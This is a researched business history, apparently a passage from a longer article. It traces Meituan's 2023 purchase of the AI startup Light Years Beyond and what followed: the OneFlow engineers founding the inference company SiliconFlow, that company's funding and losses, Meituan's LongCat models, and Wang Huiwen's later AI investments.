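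Light Years Beyond was not running out of money, so calling the purchase a bailout is misleading if it suggests otherwise. The company's bonds amounted to less than a fifth of its cash. After repaying them, it could have covered OneFlow's losses at their 2022 level for more than 80 years, although training a large model would have used up the money far sooner. It could also have closed down and repaid its investors. The purchase spared investors the delay and expense of winding up two companies in two jurisdictions, but most of the money they received was in effect already theirs.

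Li's word better describes what happened to the employees. A closure would have put about 70 people out of work and broken up a team Wang had spent four months assembling. Meituan kept them together, and TMTPost reported that it promised to support their continued work on large models.

Talent is also a believable motive, mainly because the team cost Meituan so little. Wang Xing wanted a large model and did not have one to show. Meituan reported spending RMB5.4 billion on research and development between April and June 2023, so adding 70 people would hardly have changed its budget. Even if most of them had proved useless, the company would have lost little more than their salaries.

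Meituan wrote that it had set the price by reference to the startup's cash, so the price is not evidence that it thought highly of the technology. The only technical strength it named was the team's experience with deep-learning frameworks, which came from OneFlow. It mentioned no model, finished or in training. There is also no sign of a bidding war. If Tencent, ByteDance or Kuaishou had badly wanted the team, any of them could have offered more than the startup's cash, although Wang may have preferred to sell to Meituan anyway.

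The purchase also gave Meituan less control over the engineers than its announcement suggested. Meituan wrote that it would own 100 percent of the "Light Year Group", which it defined to include OneFlow, but it was buying only the startup's minority stake in OneFlow, and Yuan Jinhui kept his shares. The published terms did not require him or anyone else on the technical team to stay.

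## What happened to the people, the company and the work after the sale

Within weeks of the sale, Meituan lost much of the technical team it had bought. Rival companies reportedly tried to hire the engineers. Yuan Jinhui left in August 2023, the month the purchase closed, and took much of the OneFlow group with him to a new company, SiliconFlow.

SiliconFlow's *History, Development and Corporate Structure*, part of its June 2026 application to list in Hong Kong, dates the company's founding to August 29, 2023. Yuan put up all the initial capital, RMB 1 million. His four co-founders were Liu Juncheng, Zeng Hua, Hu Jian and Zhao Zhen, who is almost certainly the same Zhao Zhen who owned a small part of OneFlow alongside Yuan.

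Yuan took the people but apparently not the rights to their software. SiliconFlow agreed to buy OneFlow's intellectual property only in June 2026, according to 王 in *中国最大的独立生态词元供应商硅基流动递表港交所*. That was almost three years after OneFlow's founder left. Meituan stood to benefit from the sale if it still held its minority stake in OneFlow.

### From training to inference

OneFlow had made software for training models, but SiliconFlow went into inference, the running of trained models to answer requests. It rents processors, runs other companies' models on them, and charges customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. It also installs its software in large customers' data centers.

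The engineers could reuse much of what they knew, because a large model does not fit in one processor's memory during inference either. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they would need at least eleven processors with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece, and the processors would have to exchange results for every token. The software also has to group requests from different customers so that a processor can read the weights from memory once and use them for several requests.

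The change also had commercial reasons. Few companies train large models, and those that do tend to have their own engineers, but many more want to use a model. SiliconFlow also charges customers for the requests they send, whereas OneFlow had given its framework away.

SiliconFlow began selling tokens in 2024, but most of its small revenue that year came from installations for large customers. Its public service became much better known after the Spring Festival of early 2025, when DeepSeek's models suddenly became popular. DeepSeek had published the weights of its V3 and R1 models, so anyone could run them, but few businesses had the processors and software to do so well.

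In February 2025, SiliconFlow became the first company in its industry to offer both models on Chinese chips, according to the listing application cited in 中新经纬's *AI卖水人”拟上市* (2026). American export controls had made the best Nvidia processors hard to get in China, so using local chips gave SiliconFlow another source of capacity. It also gave the company an example to show customers who doubted that Chinese chips could handle a popular service.

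By the end of 2025, SiliconFlow had served more than 10,000 business customers. Its average daily output of tokens rose 241 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, and another 255 percent by April 2026, when it reached about 578.5 billion. Daily output was therefore about 48 billion tokens in December 2024 and about 163 billion a year later. DeepSeek drew attention to SiliconFlow in early 2025, but most of the increase in daily output came in 2026.

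### Investors and losses

Alibaba led the Series A round of mid-2025, in which SiliconFlow raised RMB286 million, about US$40 million. Press reports at the time named its cloud computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, as the lead investor. SiliconFlow attributed the rise in its valuation since January mainly to its DeepSeek service, though it also acknowledged that the mood among venture investors had affected its valuations generally. The company had raised money in seven rounds by the end of June 2026:

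| Round | Agreements signed | Amount raised | Valuation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | December 2023 | RMB47 million | RMB280 million |
| Angel+ | May 2024 and January 2025 | RMB66 million | RMB566 million |
| Pre-A | January 2025 | RMB71 million | RMB985 million |
| A | May and June 2025 | RMB286 million | RMB2.29 billion |
| A+ | February and March 2026 | RMB220 million | RMB3.12 billion |
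| B | April 2026 | RMB520 million | RMB5.02 billion |
| B+ | June 2026 | RMB740 million | RMB7.74 billion |

SiliconFlow's last valuation is about US$1.1 billion, close to what investors thought Light Years Beyond was worth in May 2023. SiliconFlow took almost three years to reach that valuation, and had a working business by then.

Meituan invested through a subsidiary in the angel+ round of SiliconFlow, the company built by the engineers Meituan had lost, and held 1.05 percent of it in mid-2026. The stake would have cost about RMB11 million at the angel+ price and was worth about RMB81 million at the June 2026 valuation.

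SiliconFlow's revenue rose from RMB7.3 million in 2024 to RMB55.3 million in 2025, but 王 reported that it went from a gross profit of RMB2.9 million to a gross loss of RMB13.3 million. In 2025, SiliconFlow spent 1.24 yuan on providing the service for every yuan of revenue, before paying for research or offices.

The loss came largely from renting processors before there were enough customers to keep them busy. To use invented prices, a processor might cost 20 yuan an hour to rent and produce up to ten million tokens in that time, which sell for 4 yuan per million. If it is busy for the full hour, it earns 40 yuan, a profit of 20. If it is busy for only 40 percent of the hour, it earns 16 yuan and loses 4. A company can therefore lose money on a service that would be profitable with more customers. Better software also helps by producing more tokens per rented hour.

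SiliconFlow's net loss for 2025 was RMB345 million. That overstates how quickly it was using up money, because it includes share-based staff pay and accounting charges on investors' right to have their shares bought back. Without these, the loss was RMB187 million. The company spent RMB209 million on research and development, almost four times its revenue.

SiliconFlow was still a small supplier in 2026. It ranked fourth in China by tokens supplied in 2025 but had only 1.5 percent of the market. DoNews' *拆解硅基流动，独立“卖铲人”的生存之道* (2026) noted that it was far behind the three leaders, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu's cloud business. The article compared SiliconFlow to a tenant who sublets, since it owns neither the processors nor the models, and pointed out that investors had valued the company at more than 140 times its 2025 revenue.

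The comparison is a bit unfair to the engineers, whose software determines how many tokens each processor produces, but the weakness is real. Alibaba is SiliconFlow's largest outside shareholder, one of its suppliers of computing power and a much larger competitor. If Alibaba cut the price of tokens, it could afford to lose money for longer than SiliconFlow could. SiliconFlow's best answer is its independence. It supports more than 170 models and several makes of chip, so a customer can switch between them without changing supplier.

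SiliconFlow announced nearly RMB900 million of new funding on September 20, 2026, bringing the year's total to nearly RMB2.9 billion, according to Caixin's *模型服务商硅基流动完成近9亿元新融资 年内累计融资近29亿元* (2026). The year's three earlier rounds and the September funding add up to about RMB2.4 billion, so the announced total must include about RMB500 million from somewhere else.

SiliconFlow applied on June 30 to list in Hong Kong under rules for specialist technology companies, which can list before they make a profit. It also had to file with China's securities regulator, which received the documents on October 19, according to Eastmoney's *硅基流动赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收” 拟冲刺“AI Token工厂第一股* (2026). The regulator had started processing the filing but had not yet cleared it.

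### What remained at Meituan

It is unclear how many of the roughly 70 employees stayed at Meituan. Press reports say some of them later worked on LongCat, Meituan's family of large language models. This evidence is weak because the reports are unattributed, with no account from a named engineer or from Meituan.

The reports are plausible, since Meituan had promised to support the team's work on large models and had little reason to keep the 70 AI specialists it had acquired away from its own model. But Meituan had begun developing that model before it bought Light Years Beyond, and it lost many of the people who knew the most about software for training models. Some former employees may well have contributed to LongCat, but calling it the completion of Light Years Beyond's unfinished model would overstate the connection.

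By early 2026, Meituan's *LongCat* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 19 models, including language models with 562 billion parameters and models that generate or edit images.

Meituan released the much larger LongCat-2.0 on June 30, 2026, three years and a day after it signed the agreement to buy Light Years Beyond. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, about the same as DeepSeek's V4-pro. Meituan both trained and ran it on Chinese chips, whereas DeepSeek had used them only to run V4-pro, according to *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026). Training a model is harder on the chips than running one, because it takes far more computation and thousands of processors have to work together for long periods.

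Meituan did not name the chipmaker but said it had used a Huawei library for communication between chips, so the chips were probably Huawei's. OneFlow's framework was designed to plan this kind of communication. Meituan described its equipment as "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", but a superpod is a large group of chips, so the figure probably refers to individual chips. 罗 (2026), in *详解美团AI*, put the number at 50,000.

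On November 2, 2026, Meituan followed with LongCat-2.5, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them, or 3 percent, for each token. It therefore needs much less computation than a model that uses all its parameters every time. TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) reported that Meituan had improved the model's understanding of images and its ability to work on long programming projects. Meituan turned AI agents' failures at real tasks into repeatable training exercises.

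Wang Xing wanted these models mainly for Meituan's own services. He told investors that Meituan would not become a "token factory", the Chinese press's name for companies like SiliconFlow. Luo described an assistant in the Meituan app that can find and book a table for six at seven o'clock at a Sichuan restaurant near the user's office. Another product, CatPaw, can go through a small restaurant's reviews and orders after closing time and suggest what to prepare for the next day. Outside developers can also use LongCat-2.5 through Meituan's online platform, but selling access is not the main purpose.

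In February and March 2026, Meituan encouraged all its employees to "raise lobsters", slang for running AI agents. Wang Puzhong, the head of its core local business, said in a speech that the bill rose to more than ten million yuan a day and that the agents' mistakes disrupted real operations (陆, 2026, *曾经日耗千万“养虾”，王莆中聊美团AI应用四阶段*). At that rate, Meituan would have spent the price of Light Years Beyond in less than seven months.

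The startup's legal entity, a Beijing company, seems to have outlasted its original project. It reportedly changed its legal representative, the person who can sign on its behalf, in late 2025. If so, it was still registered more than two years after the sale, though a company can stay registered with no staff or product of its own.

Any connection to Tabbit, an AI web browser, is also unconfirmed. 陆's report that Meituan opened Tabbit to public testing on March 2, 2026 does not connect the browser with Light Years Beyond. Even if the old company's name appeared in the browser's legal documents, that would not show that the 2023 team had built it, because large companies often use whichever subsidiary is convenient.

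### Wang Huiwen's return

Wang Xing announced in April 2024 that Wang Huiwen had recovered and would return to Meituan as an adviser. By late 2024, Wang Huiwen was leading GN06, a team making AI companions and chatbots, according to KrASIA's *Meituan co-founder returns to lead company’s AI ambitions*. GN may stand for Guangnian, the first part of his startup's Chinese name.

GN06 had unusual freedom. It reported directly to Wang and worked separately from Meituan's main businesses and its existing AI teams. Wang interviewed candidates for product and operations jobs himself, although he had said in 2020 that he did not like managing people. The team's main app, Wow, let users create and talk to characters with their own personalities, voices and appearances. Meituan had launched it in November 2023, before Wang came back. Job advertisements listed North America as a priority market.

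A companion app was a much smaller undertaking than building a Chinese OpenAI, and it suited Wang better. Such an app depends on knowing what users enjoy and why they come back, which he had spent his career learning. He could also use an existing model and start getting user feedback within weeks.

Wang was investing again within six months of giving up his company for health reasons. In December 2023 he took part in SiliconFlow's first funding round. He paid RMB5 million for shares at the same price as the other investors, and only RMB30,499 for a second block that would have cost about RMB6.9 million at that price. KrASIA reported that Wang was also an adviser to SiliconFlow, so the second block may have been payment for his advice.

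The two blocks made up about 4.2 percent of SiliconFlow after the round. If Wang kept all the shares, later rounds would have reduced his stake to about 2 percent by June 2026, worth some RMB160 million at that month's share price. He had received one yuan for Light Years Beyond, but he could profit from SiliconFlow, which its engineers founded next.

Wang reportedly invested a total of about US$70 million in Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, more than the US$50 million he had promised his own startup. This let him back people who already knew how to build models, without having to recruit or manage them. It was close to his first idea in February 2023, which was to join someone else's company.

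In February 2026, three years after his first posts about AI, Wang made another public call, for startups building on OpenClaw. OpenClaw is software for running AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer. This time he wanted companies that would build products on existing models.

### Other startups of 2023

Some startups that raised money at the same time as Light Years Beyond lasted much longer. Wang Xiaochuan's company, Baichuan, was valued at US$2.8 billion in July 2024, but it reorganised around healthcare in March 2025 and was much more specialised by 2026. Moonshot AI continued to develop general models. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.
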